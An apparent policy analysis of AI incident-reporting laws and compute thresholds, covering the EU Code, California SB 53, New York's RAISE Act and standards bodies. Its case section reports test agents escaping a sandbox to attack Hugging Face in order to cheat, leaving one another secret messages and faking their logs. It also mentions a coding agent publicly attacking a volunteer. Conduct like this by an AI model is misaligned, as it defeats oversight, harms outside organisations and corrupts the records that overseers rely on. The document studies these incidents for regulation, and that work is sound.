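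Article 73 of the AI Act sets a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring. The law firm Latham & Watkins lists the deadlines as two days for widespread infringements and critical infrastructure, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious incidents. Unlike the Code, Article 73 has no five-day deadline for hacking. In draft guidance on Article 73, the European Commission (2025) says it wants to align this reporting system with the OECD's framework wherever possible. The OECD's format could make reports easier to compare, but it doesn't set a deadline for submitting them.

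California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets a higher bar for what counts as an incident. It has four categories:

- somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

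A catastrophic risk is a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The fourth category excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. Amendments to the bill limited some categories to incidents that cause actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025).

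New York copied California's definition but gave developers less time to report. Governor Kathy Hochul announced a deadline of 72 hours after a developer determines that an incident has occurred. Any incident that California exempts from reporting because nobody was hurt is also exempt in New York.

### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was testing how well agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model could exploit software flaws. It had turned off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests and confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that the agents used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet and attack Hugging Face. The agents were reportedly looking for information that would help them cheat on the test (Fortune, 2026).

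The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. According to KQED, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July and described more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. Each deadline in the table runs from 20 July.

| Rule | Did it require a report? | Last day to report |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Probably, as a serious cybersecurity breach | 25 July |
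| California's SB 53 | No, according to the state | 4 August, if the breach had qualified |
| New York's RAISE Act | No, because it wasn't yet in force | 23 July, if it had been in force and the breach had qualified |
| OECD framework | No | None |

OpenAI has signed the Code, which explicitly lists cyberattacks among serious cybersecurity breaches. The case is a little less certain because one of the models was unreleased and the AI Act mainly covers models that companies have put on the market, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The Commission couldn't have done much about a missed deadline at the time. Its powers to request information and enforce the rules began on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

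In California, the breach could qualify only under the deception category, because nobody was killed or injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought it was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, because public accounts didn't cover whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. In late August, after the state official had testified, METR's investigation found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. This makes deception much easier to argue. The exception for tests that provoke deception probably doesn't apply, because the test was designed to measure hacking ability.

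The remaining condition for mandatory reporting is harder to meet, because the incident must show a materially increased risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. Agents that can break into Hugging Face might be able to break into a hospital, but Arnold and Llerena consider the link between this breach and a catastrophe fairly remote. They also point out that a company may have to investigate an incident thoroughly to learn whether it must report it, even though regulators want reports partly to ensure that incidents are investigated.

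OpenAI's public statement on 21 July came before any of the deadlines, so a legal duty to report wouldn't have sped up the first announcement, but it could have produced more information. OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, but it let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate only the period from 26 June to 13 July. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. A final report under the EU Code would have to explain the root cause, including any failure of the safeguards. California's form covers little more than OpenAI had already published.

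A duty to report near misses might have helped earlier. If OpenAI had been required to report agents getting around their restrictions in May or June, a regulator could have asked about its sandbox before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

### The Medicare portal

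An AI system accessed a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. The Australian government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days later.

If the developer had known on the first day and the access counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, the EU Code would have required a report by 23 June, 79 days before Australia found out. California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 3 July, but access to a portal wouldn't have to be reported there unless it caused serious harm or met the strict test for deception.

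However, if the developer discovered the access only on 8 September, it could have told Australia two days later and met every deadline in the table of rules. So the 84 days show that the warning came late, but not that anyone broke a reporting rule. Deadlines that run from discovery are fair to a company that couldn't have known sooner, but they also give more time to a company that doesn't look for incidents. To address this, a rule could require developers to monitor their agents and to report both when an incident began and when they discovered it. The Code already calls for the start and end dates.

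A more basic gap is that a developer could file on time under both the Code and SB 53 without telling Australia anything, because those reports go to European and Californian authorities. OpenAI's June blueprint would require developers to notify an organisation whose systems their model breaks into during development or testing. That would probably have been more useful to Medicare than a report to California.

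### The same attack with a downloaded model

Suppose an unknown person downloads an open-weight model, connects it to hacking tools and attacks Hugging Face in the same way. Hugging Face detects an automated intruder, as it did in July, and publishes an account. But no developer can search its logs and announce five days later that the agents were its own.

| Party | What it could detect | Duty under these rules |
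|---|---|---|
| Developer | Usually nothing, until someone identifies the model | EU Code: report within five days of learning that its model was involved. California: report only in cases of death, injury or catastrophic harm |
| Host | Prompts and actions if it runs the model as a service, but much less if it only rents out machines | None |
| Deployer (the attacker) | Everything | None that an anonymous criminal is likely to obey |
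| Victim | The intrusion, but often not which model carried it out | None, though California accepts reports from anyone |

In California, a developer has less to report once it publishes a model's weights. The first category, unauthorised access to weights, hardly applies when anyone can download them. The deception category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, and the developer has no controls on other people's computers. The developer must still report harm to people or catastrophic damage.

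The EU Code deals with this a little better. It expects developers to look for incidents in media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases, and to make it easier for users and companies that modify the model to report what they see. An open-weight developer could put a reporting address on its download page. A hospital might then report that its agent had malfunctioned, but someone using the model to attack the hospital would not report the attack.

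Victims can report incidents through a confidential portal for developers and the public, linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Other laws may require them to report, for example when someone steals personal data. But a data breach report may not mention AI, so the office that monitors AI incidents might not see it.

Matias and Zhang (2026), who work with Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, make a broader version of this argument in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a memo responding to New York's law. They argue that requiring reports only from frontier developers misses open models and agents. They want companies throughout the supply chain to report, under rules that consider how independently an agent acts, where people use it and which tools it has. For example, a small model that can send payments may need closer attention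 than a much larger one that can only answer questions.

In June 2026, for example, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that AI models anyone can download and run locally could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads between devices. Running such a worm would not require a frontier company's service, so no frontier company would be able to notice it.

The argument is convincing for hosts, which often have better evidence than anyone except the attacker. A host that finds a customer's agents attacking another company should have to report it, whether or not it trained the model. The duty is harder to extend to everyone who builds an agent. Matias and Zhang say that hundreds of thousands of agent tools were in circulation by early 2026, and a regulator would get more reports than it could handle if each mistake required one. They recognise part of the problem,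 and call for infrastructure that makes reporting easier and standards for what a report should contain.

### Lessons from health and aviation

Under the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, a country must report even a single case of smallpox, without waiting to see how many people die, so that other countries have time to prepare.

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, apply the same idea to AI. They propose eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response:

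1. Did AI help to cause it?
2. Does an existing rule exclude it, as some do for military uses?
3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone take its weights, or did its developer lose control of it?
4. Does it share a cause with other recent incidents?
5. What kind of harm did it do, and how severe was the harm?
6. Does containing it require several countries to work together?
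7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. If it was a near miss, did it reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share?

Like the smallpox rule, the third criterion requires escalation even if nobody has been harmed. Gomez and colleagues reserve it for dangers that leave little time to intervene and are likely to cause severe, irreversible harm, and where no single party can see both the warning and the damage. The Hugging Face breach would probably qualify as a loss of control, so other governments could have heard about it without anyone first proving a billion dollars in damage.

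They tested the criteria on ten cases to see what an assessor would have done with the available evidence. Five cases called for escalation, two for an alert and three for no international response. One of the alerts involved a coding agent that researched and publicly attacked a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project. Nobody identified the agent's operator or the underlying model, which is much the same problem as with the downloaded model, but in a real case.

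In one of the cases that called for no response, OpenAI had allegedly not told the authorities about violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting. The criteria excluded this case because the AI had not helped cause the attack, which is consistent with their definition of an AI incident. But the case shows that a rule about what models do won't cover everything a company notices.

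Ten cases are too few to show how well the criteria work. The researchers also tested their own design and acknowledge that other assessors might judge some cases differently. The tests are more useful for finding gaps in the criteria. For example, thousands of people used the Grok chatbot to make sexualised images of others without their consent. At the peak, they made about 6,700 images an hour. A rule that applied to each image separately could understate how serious this was. EU financial rules address a similar problem by requiring firms to count computer failures together when they have the same cause.

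Some harms have no clear beginning. OpenAI has reported that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. This doesn't mean that ChatGPT caused them, and filing a separate incident report for each user wouldn't be useful. Gomez and colleagues suggest monitoring the rate of such signs and requiring a report when it rises unusually. Each host of an open-weight model could do this for its own users, but nobody could calculate the rate across all copies.

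Aviation offers a model for learning from near misses. A pilot who admits to misreading an instrument may help the next pilot avoid a crash. Under Annex 13 to the international convention on civil aviation, investigators examine near misses without trying to assign blame. The EU uses both mandatory and voluntary reports, protects the people who report, and removes identifying details.

The comparison between aviation and AI works best for closed models and company tests. Investigators can identify an airliner by its registration number and call its operator, but a downloaded model has no registration number and no operator they can call. A no-blame policy also won't persuade criminals to explain how an attack went wrong.

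### What a report on an agent should contain

If a chatbot gives one dangerous answer, the prompt and reply may be enough to explain it. But an agent may read a web page containing a hidden instruction on Monday, save a note from it and act on the note on Thursday. An investigator who sees only Thursday's action could miss the instruction.

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on consultations with 23 experts to list what to record when someone compromises an agent's security: the agent's messages and written reasoning, everything it stored or read, the tools it used, the other agents it communicated with, and whose permissions it had. The paper also calls for the record to distinguish what the agent was allowed to do from what it did. For example, the rules might require a person to approve each payment an agent makes, while in practice the person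 approves fifty at a time without reading them.

The AI Act already requires high-risk systems to keep logs, which companies must retain for at least six months. But it doesn't require the logs to include details such as tool use or changes to memory. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that six months may be too short if an attacker plants false information gradually. They studied agents that attackers had compromised. OpenAI's agents were themselves the attackers in July, but investigators need many of the same records in both cases.

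An agent may also tamper with the evidence, as OpenAI's agents did when they faked parts of their logs, so it shouldn't be able to edit the only copy. The developer of a closed model can keep a second copy on a system the agent can't reach. The developer of an open-weight model can recommend this, but only whoever runs the model can do it, so a logging requirement has to cover deployers and hosts to be much use.

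Pustozerova and colleagues offer expert opinion rather than a tested reporting system, and they leave open which details should be mandatory and how to store so much data cheaply. A small company might reasonably object to saving everything its agents read. It could keep complete records for agents that can spend money or change other systems, and shorter records for an agent that only sorts email.

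### Too many reports, lawsuits and leaks

California's Office of Emergency Services defends its narrow threshold by saying that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable", according to Mission Local. The concern is fair because METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated in tests. If each instance required an urgent report, the report of a serious escape could be lost among hundreds of trivial ones.

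But avoiding this doesn't require a threshold of 50 casualties. Arnold and Llerena argue that more incidents should be reportable if the reports are short, and that the strictest definitions should apply only to more burdensome duties. They also suggest periodic reports for less urgent events. California already requires large frontier developers to send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Developers could send a summary of failed escape attempts with them. If an agent reached another organisation's systems, the developer would have to send a short notice within days and a full explanation later.

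The laws already partly address the problem of duplicate reports. California can let developers comply with a federal reporting rule if that rule is at least as strict as its own. The Commission's draft guidance would let companies in some sectors report most incidents under their sector's existing rules. A common international form could reduce the work further, even if each country kept its own deadline.

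Companies also worry that a report will become evidence against them in court. The Commission says that reporting a serious incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that it is unclear whether this will hold in practice. California's incentive to report is weak, because a large developer that conceals an incident risks a penalty of at most $1 million per violation, which may seem small next to a lawsuit over a billion dollars in damage.

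Reporting rules could follow aviation in protecting people who report honestly and promptly. A company could still have to pay for the harm it caused. A rule could forbid regulators from using a prompt report as the sole basis for a fine, while making the penalty for concealment much larger. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the risk of safety incidents when they disclose certain dangers or violations to the authorities, which makes concealment riskier.

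Finally, a report can leak trade secrets or show attackers what to do. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and from 2027 the state will publish only anonymous, combined information each year. With so few frontier developers, readers may still be able to guess which company had the incident. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that someone could attack a company to force it to reveal confidential information in its report. They recommend separating the evidence a company keeps from the details it discloses.

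Secrecy can also do harm, because the next hospital can't learn from a report that a state office keeps to itself. Arnold and Llerena criticise state laws that restrict sharing information from companies' internal assessments. The AI Act allows European authorities to exchange confidential information with other countries under suitable agreements. For a software flaw like the one OpenAI's agents exploited, the usual practice is to tell the software's maker first and publish the details once a fix is available.

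That works less well when the flaw is in an open-weight model. If a report describes a new way to make the model help with a biological weapon, the developer can publish a safer version, but the method will still work on old copies. Regulators might have to keep that part of the report confidential for as long as people use the model, while warning the hosts that can block the method on their own services.

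## Which developers do the thresholds catch, and do they protect incumbents?

California's incident reporting rules apply only to developers that have trained a large enough model, and its strictest duties apply only to those that also have enough revenue. New York and Illinois use the same two tests, while the European Union mainly looks at training compute. These thresholds determine whether a capable open-weight model falls outside the rules, and whether a new company has to meet duties written with OpenAI in mind.

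### Compute and revenue

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. It can try to show that the model is less dangerous than its compute suggests. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold on other grounds, such as its benchmark results or how many businesses use it. The developer's revenue is not a criterion for either the presumption or designation.

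The American states set their threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. The law reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines anyone who has trained such a model as a frontier developer. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year is a "large" frontier developer and must publish and follow a safety framework. The same two numbers appear in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and in Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

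| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10²⁵ operations | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ |
| Revenue test for the strictest duties | None | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
| Open weights | Exempt from some duties, unless the model poses systemic risk | Publishing weights counts as deployment | Publishing weights counts as deployment | Publishing weights counts as deployment |
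| Yearly independent audit | No | No | No | From 2028, for large developers |

The states agree partly because of a late change in New York. Governor Hochul signed one version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a heavily amended one on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The original defined a large developer by its spending on compute, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that lawmakers replaced this with California's revenue test. They also dropped a rule, mentioned in Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, that covered some models derived from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million. A company that cheaply distils a competitor's model can now stay outside New York's law.

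A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue has few duties. In California it must report critical incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and publish a transparency report with each new model. The report needs little more than a contact, a release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. New York imposes similar duties, but its attorney general can seek the act's civil penalties only from large developers.

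### How each law treats open weights

The EU exempts developers of some open models from writing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and distribute the model. The developer still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. The exemption doesn't apply if the model poses systemic risk, so the Act covers both open and closed developers at the frontier.

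The state laws define deployment as making a model available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which includes publishing its weights. New York exempts academic research at the state's universities and a public research consortium, but not open-weight developers. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says the laws apply to effectively any major frontier developer in the world, because its models only have to be accessible to users in one of the three states. The laws would cover Moonshot if it exceeded the compute threshold, though collecting a fine from it could be difficult.

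The revenue test still favours open-weight developers. Suppose two companies each train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. One sells access and earns $600 million a year, while the other publishes its weights and earns $50 million from support contracts. Only the company selling access has to publish a framework and, in Illinois, pay for an audit. The other company's model could be just as capable, and nobody can recall it. Meta wouldn't benefit in the same way, because its advertising revenue counts too.

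Companies that adapt open models also appear to be exempt. In California and New York, compute from the original training run counts toward whether a model is a frontier model. But a company is a frontier developer only if it has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold itself. On the most natural reading, a forty-person company that fine-tunes someone else's model is outside the law. This helps a company adapting a model to hospital records, but it would also exempt a company that strips out a model's safeguards and publishes the result.

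### A capable model below the line

A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as 6 × active parameters × training tokens. For each token, the model performs about two operations per active parameter to make a prediction, and training takes about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. Active parameters are the ones the model uses for a given token. Many recent models use only a small share of their weights at a time, so they need much less compute to train than their total size suggests.

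Take a model with 49 billion active parameters, and suppose its developer trained it on 30 trillion tokens:

6 × 49 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 8.8 × 10²⁴ operations

That is 12% below the EU threshold. The table compares it with two hypothetical models and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters for every token.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Over the EU line? | Over the states' line? |
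|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient model | 49 billion | 30 trillion | 8.8 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| The same model, trained for longer | 49 billion | 35 trillion | 1.03 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Very large model | 400 billion | 50 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

If the efficient model were close to today's frontier, the EU would presume that a two-year-old Llama posed systemic risk but would not presume the same of the efficient model, which would be much more capable. A rich company could therefore have to do more for an old model that hardly anyone fears than a competitor does for a new one. The Commission could correct this by designating the efficient model, but it would first have to notice the problem. The states' compute test would cover neither model.

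The developer could also choose whether to cross the threshold. Training the efficient model on 35 trillion tokens instead of 30 trillion would take it over, and so could enough reinforcement learning, since later training counts towards the total. A developer that wanted to avoid the presumption could stop training a little earlier.

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025), an American think tank, reported that outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded California's threshold. DeepSeek's latest models at the time did not, although CAISI had found them far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking than similar American models. More companies have probably exceeded the threshold since, but training has also become more efficient. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take fewer than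 10²⁵ within four years.

SB 53's findings state that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, with input from the open-source community among others. But it must keep them aimed at models and developers "at the frontier". If legislators raise the compute threshold as the frontier advances, models could drop out of coverage without becoming any safer.

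A test based on capability would avoid this. Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* describes a state-commissioned report from June 2025 that recommended considering capabilities, the number of commercial users and the level of risk as well as compute. But California also wants companies to know before training whether the law will cover them, and outsiders to be able to check. A company can plan its compute and look up its revenue, but it can't be sure what a model will be able to do.

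### How rules could protect incumbents

People who worry about entrenchment point out that many compliance costs are fixed. Suppose any company has to spend $5 million a year on writing a framework, running tests and paying an auditor. That is 0.025% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and 10% for one that earns $50 million. The larger company can even benefit from the rule, because the costs burden its smaller competitor much more.

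Incumbents may also shape the tests. All three state laws require large developers to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", and that consensus will mostly come from companies that already have safety teams. If those practices came to include a test like OpenAI's million-dollar attack on gpt-oss, few newcomers could match it. OpenAI says standards should not favour particular companies, but it could cause this problem unintentionally.

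Auditors are also scarce, so a newcomer could find that every competent one is already working for OpenAI or Google. In Illinois, a company has 90 days to hire an auditor after it first qualifies as a large developer, or until the start of 2028 if that is later. The company and its auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the audit's result. An auditor may still earn most of its income from the company's competitors, but it must explain how it manages conflicts of interest.

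Finally, delays hurt companies that have nothing else to sell. A start-up that spends $10 million a month loses that amount if it has to wait 30 days for a government test, while an established laboratory can keep selling last year's model.

### What the evidence shows

There is little direct evidence about frontier AI rules because most are new. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated that a company without a quality management system would pay €193,000–330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. The estimate covered high-risk AI systems, such as hiring software, and predates the duties for general-purpose models. Frontier testing could easily cost much more.

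If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $14 million and one of 10²⁶ about $140 million, before salaries and failed experiments. A $1 million compliance bill would add 7% to the cost of computing at the EU's threshold and 0.7% at the states' threshold. The worry about fixed compliance costs is therefore considerably stronger in Europe, where a company can become subject to the full duties with a much smaller training budget and no revenue.

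Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, shows how regulation can concentrate a market. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology vendors in the week after enforcement began in 2018. They were more likely to drop small vendors, so the vendor market became about 17% more concentrated. The GDPR applied to companies of almost every size, and the best argument for a size threshold is that rules without one can hurt small companies in this way.

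Companies' statements don't settle whether the thresholds protect incumbents. In June 2024, Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, organised a letter from more than a hundred of them against SB 1047, California's earlier safety bill. In July 2025, Mistral's chief executive joined other European executives in asking the EU to pause the AI Act for two years, yet within weeks Mistral had signed the EU's Code of Practice. A company can find a rule expensive and still be able to comply with it. OpenAI also opposed SB 1047, so large companies don't always welcome regulation. But a company may come to favour a rule once it has paid to comply and its competitors haven't.

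Supporters of the state laws reply that the thresholds spare small companies almost entirely. One stated aim of SB 53 is to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. A developer with $50 million in revenue doesn't need the $5 million compliance programme in any of the three states. A company that grows from $490 million to $510 million in revenue does have to adopt a framework, undergo an Illinois audit, and meet New York's filing and fee requirements within a short time, but a company that size can usually afford a compliance department.

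Shared rules also save developers work. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says that Illinois adopted substantially the same core requirements as California and New York, so a developer can probably use one framework for all three with small changes. If every state had written its own tests, a newcomer could not have afforded the legal work that OpenAI could.

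It is harder to say whether public tests would help newcomers more than private ones. SB 53 doesn't prescribe standards for what companies disclose, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill. This keeps compliance costs low, but a new company has to guess how much testing officials and customers will consider enough, and OpenAI's framework is an obvious reference point. A published test with a clear pass mark would remove that guesswork. It would be worse than the current arrangement only if incumbents had written it to suit themselves.

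### The Carnegie study and California's auditors

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), which Carnegie published on 10 November, studies how California should put SB 53 into practice. It presents the law as a response to a dilemma in which early rules may lock in bad policies because AI changes so fast, but waiting may leave society vulnerable. Under SB 53, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies check their claims. The phrase "trust but verify" comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025).

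Singer and colleagues say a few early decisions will shape California's approach for years, including which companies to cover, how detailed the frameworks should be, and how officials should sort through incident reports. They call SB 53 a critical first step but say the state needs more capacity to evaluate models, enough information about serious incidents, and a response to recursive self-improvement. So far the law relies more on trust than on verification, since a large developer can write a vague framework and comply with it.

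The study's contributors also show how small this field is. Tino Cuéllar, who co-wrote it, now works for Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on it, now works for OpenAI. Michael Chen, another co-writer, has joined the California office that receives incident reports. All three finished their work on the study before they moved, and none of this shows bias. But a company that can hire such people will find it easier to influence how officials apply the law than a start-up that can't.

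California has begun to regulate the people who would do the verifying. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains how they work together:

- AB 1405 requires auditors to register with the state from 1 January 2029 before they can sell audits of compliance with California's AI laws. They may not review their own earlier work, and they must keep their records for at least ten years.
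- SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier of "independent verification organisations", whose credentials come from the state.

Neither of California's new AI laws requires a developer to have an audit, although Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said the state can't expect industry to "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. An audit can help reduce a company's legal liability for harm, according to Mondaq. Voluntary audits could therefore still favour incumbents, because only companies that can afford one would get this protection.

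The independence rules may also make auditors scarcer at first. An auditor can't assign someone to a company's audit if that person held material responsibility for the same subject there in the past 12 months. The rule is reasonable, but many of the people who can test a frontier model learned how at one of the companies that needs an audit. Newsom has since moved some deadlines forward. Officials must publish criteria for the verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and complete the main work on the registry by 1 December, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. The December deadline would leave only a month before Illinois starts requiring audits.

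In November, a report for Newsom proposed going much further, including mandatory independent testing. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that Rif Saurous of METR had told state senators that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories. The proposals include licensing auditors and possibly having the state assign them. State assignment could help newcomers as well as the public, because a large laboratory could no longer reserve the best auditors by paying more.

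It isn't clear how many companies these rules would affect. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) says all AI companies would have to follow the state's baseline standards, while UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* says major developers of advanced models would have to. A company with forty employees might be covered under the first account but not the second. The report isn't binding, so legislators can still decide which companies to cover.

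Another proposal would require developers of large AI systems to show that they can shut their models down in an emergency. Applying this requirement to downloaded copies would effectively ban open weights above the threshold. Legislators could avoid the ban by covering only copies the developer controls, as amendments to SB 1047 did, but a shutdown order would then achieve little once people had downloaded the model.

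### Making room for newcomers

*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, lists five criteria for any intervention. Two of them are to avoid systematically disadvantaging cautious laboratories and to avoid new regulatory machinery that could concentrate power in a few companies. These two can conflict. If newcomers don't have to test their models, a cautious company has higher costs than a careless start-up, but if everyone has to pay for the same tests, the start-up may never get far enough to compete.

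Graduated duties partly resolve this. California already requires less of frontier developers with lower revenue, but revenue doesn't measure how dangerous a developer's model is. It would be better to choose the tests based on the model's capabilities and use the developer's revenue to decide who pays for them. The company that earns $50 million from support contracts would then face the same test as OpenAI for whether its model can help someone make biological weapons, but CAISI or another public body could run it for free.

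Free testing has to be quick to be useful. If a public laboratory had ten staff and forty models waiting, developers would face a delay instead of a fee, and the delay would hurt a start-up more than Google. Large developers could pay for extra staff. New York already charges them "pro rata shares" of the cost of administering its law, but it is unclear from the clause whether a company's share depends on its revenue. If the state divided the bill equally, a company that had just passed $500 million would pay as much as Google.

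Newcomers also need computing power. SB 53 set up a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster at the University of California for start-ups and researchers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Newsom's advisers suggest funding it with a surcharge on the fees AI companies pay auditors. Large laboratories would pay most of the surcharge, but it would also make audits more expensive for newcomers that need them. Small companies should therefore probably be exempt.

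Reusable assessments would cut costs without lowering the standard. If federal rules are at least equivalent to Illinois's own and also require independent audits, the state has to name them as rules developers can follow instead. A separate bill from the Illinois General Assembly would go further by accepting a developer's agreement to be bound by the safety and security requirements adopted under the EU's AI Act, so a company could reuse its EU compliance work in Illinois.

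Reusing test results could especially help open-weight developers. If Alibaba had tested a Qwen model thoroughly, a small company that adapted it could rely on those results and test only what it had changed. That would work for a new translation feature, but not for extra training in hacking, which could invalidate the earlier results. The rules would need to specify which changes require a new test.

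Giving small developers seats in the drafting process is the cheapest of these measures and probably the easiest to do badly. A small start-up can't spare an engineer for a year of committee meetings, so an open invitation will mostly attract companies with policy departments. Officials could pay small developers for their time, publish drafts early and ask for short written comments. Before adopting a test, they could also try it on a small open-weight developer's model to see whether a company without OpenAI's staff can run it.

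## Who would write the international standards, and would they bind anyone?

Seven bodies could each write part of an international standard for frontier AI, including a public test with a clear pass mark, which would help newcomers. They differ in who votes and how quickly they work. None can make a developer follow the standard unless a government, customer or insurer adopts it.

### The seven bodies

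Government institutes have the most experience of testing frontier models. The Network, which wrote July's guidance on question-and-answer tests, brings together institutes from nine countries and the EU. It first met in November 2024 and published that guidance about 20 months later. UK AISI and CAISI also test models independently, sometimes before release, and can develop methods without waiting for the other members.

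SC 42, the AI committee that ISO shares with the International Electrotechnical Commission, is slower and much broader. Each country has one vote, whatever the size of its AI industry. A draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), a policy brief, notes that the committee waits for members to propose something the market needs rather than setting its own agenda. The committee has published documents on terminology, risk management and the robustness of neural networks. ISO charges for most of its standards, so a small developer may have to pay to read rules that its customers expect it to follow.

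The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing standards to support the AI Act. Their members are national standards bodies from across Europe, including Britain's. CEN and CENELEC missed the European Commission's April 2025 deadline for the first set. Those standards are for high-risk systems such as hiring software, so standards for frontier models will probably come later.

Companies can move faster because they need fewer people to agree. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. OpenAI also helped found the newer Appia Foundation, which the Linux Foundation hosts. Appia plans to turn existing standards into criteria that outside assessors can check. If it succeeds, a hospital buying an AI product could reuse an assessment of the underlying model instead of paying for another.

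| Body | What gives its work force | Voice for open-weight developers | Voice for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Network | Members' own laws and testing agreements | No seat | Not a member |
| CAISI | Voluntary agreements with developers | Can join a consortium led by its parent agency | None |
| UK AISI | Voluntary agreements, and influence on British regulators | No formal seat | None |
| ISO/IEC SC 42 | Laws and contracts that refer to its standards | Through national delegations | Full member, with one vote |
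| CEN and CENELEC | Regulators presume that a company following an approved standard complies with the matching duties in the AI Act | Through national delegations | None |
| Frontier Model Forum | Its members' promises | Meta, which also keeps some models closed | No Chinese company among the founders or the two that joined in 2024 |
| Appia Foundation | Contracts that ask for its assessments | Its host signed July's letter defending open weights | Only through companies that join |

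OpenAI says it is active in nine standards groups, including SC 42, the Frontier Model Forum and Appia, and that is far more than a small company could follow. Open-weight developers will probably be represented by large companies that publish some weights and sell access to other models, and whose interests differ from those of a start-up that publishes everything.

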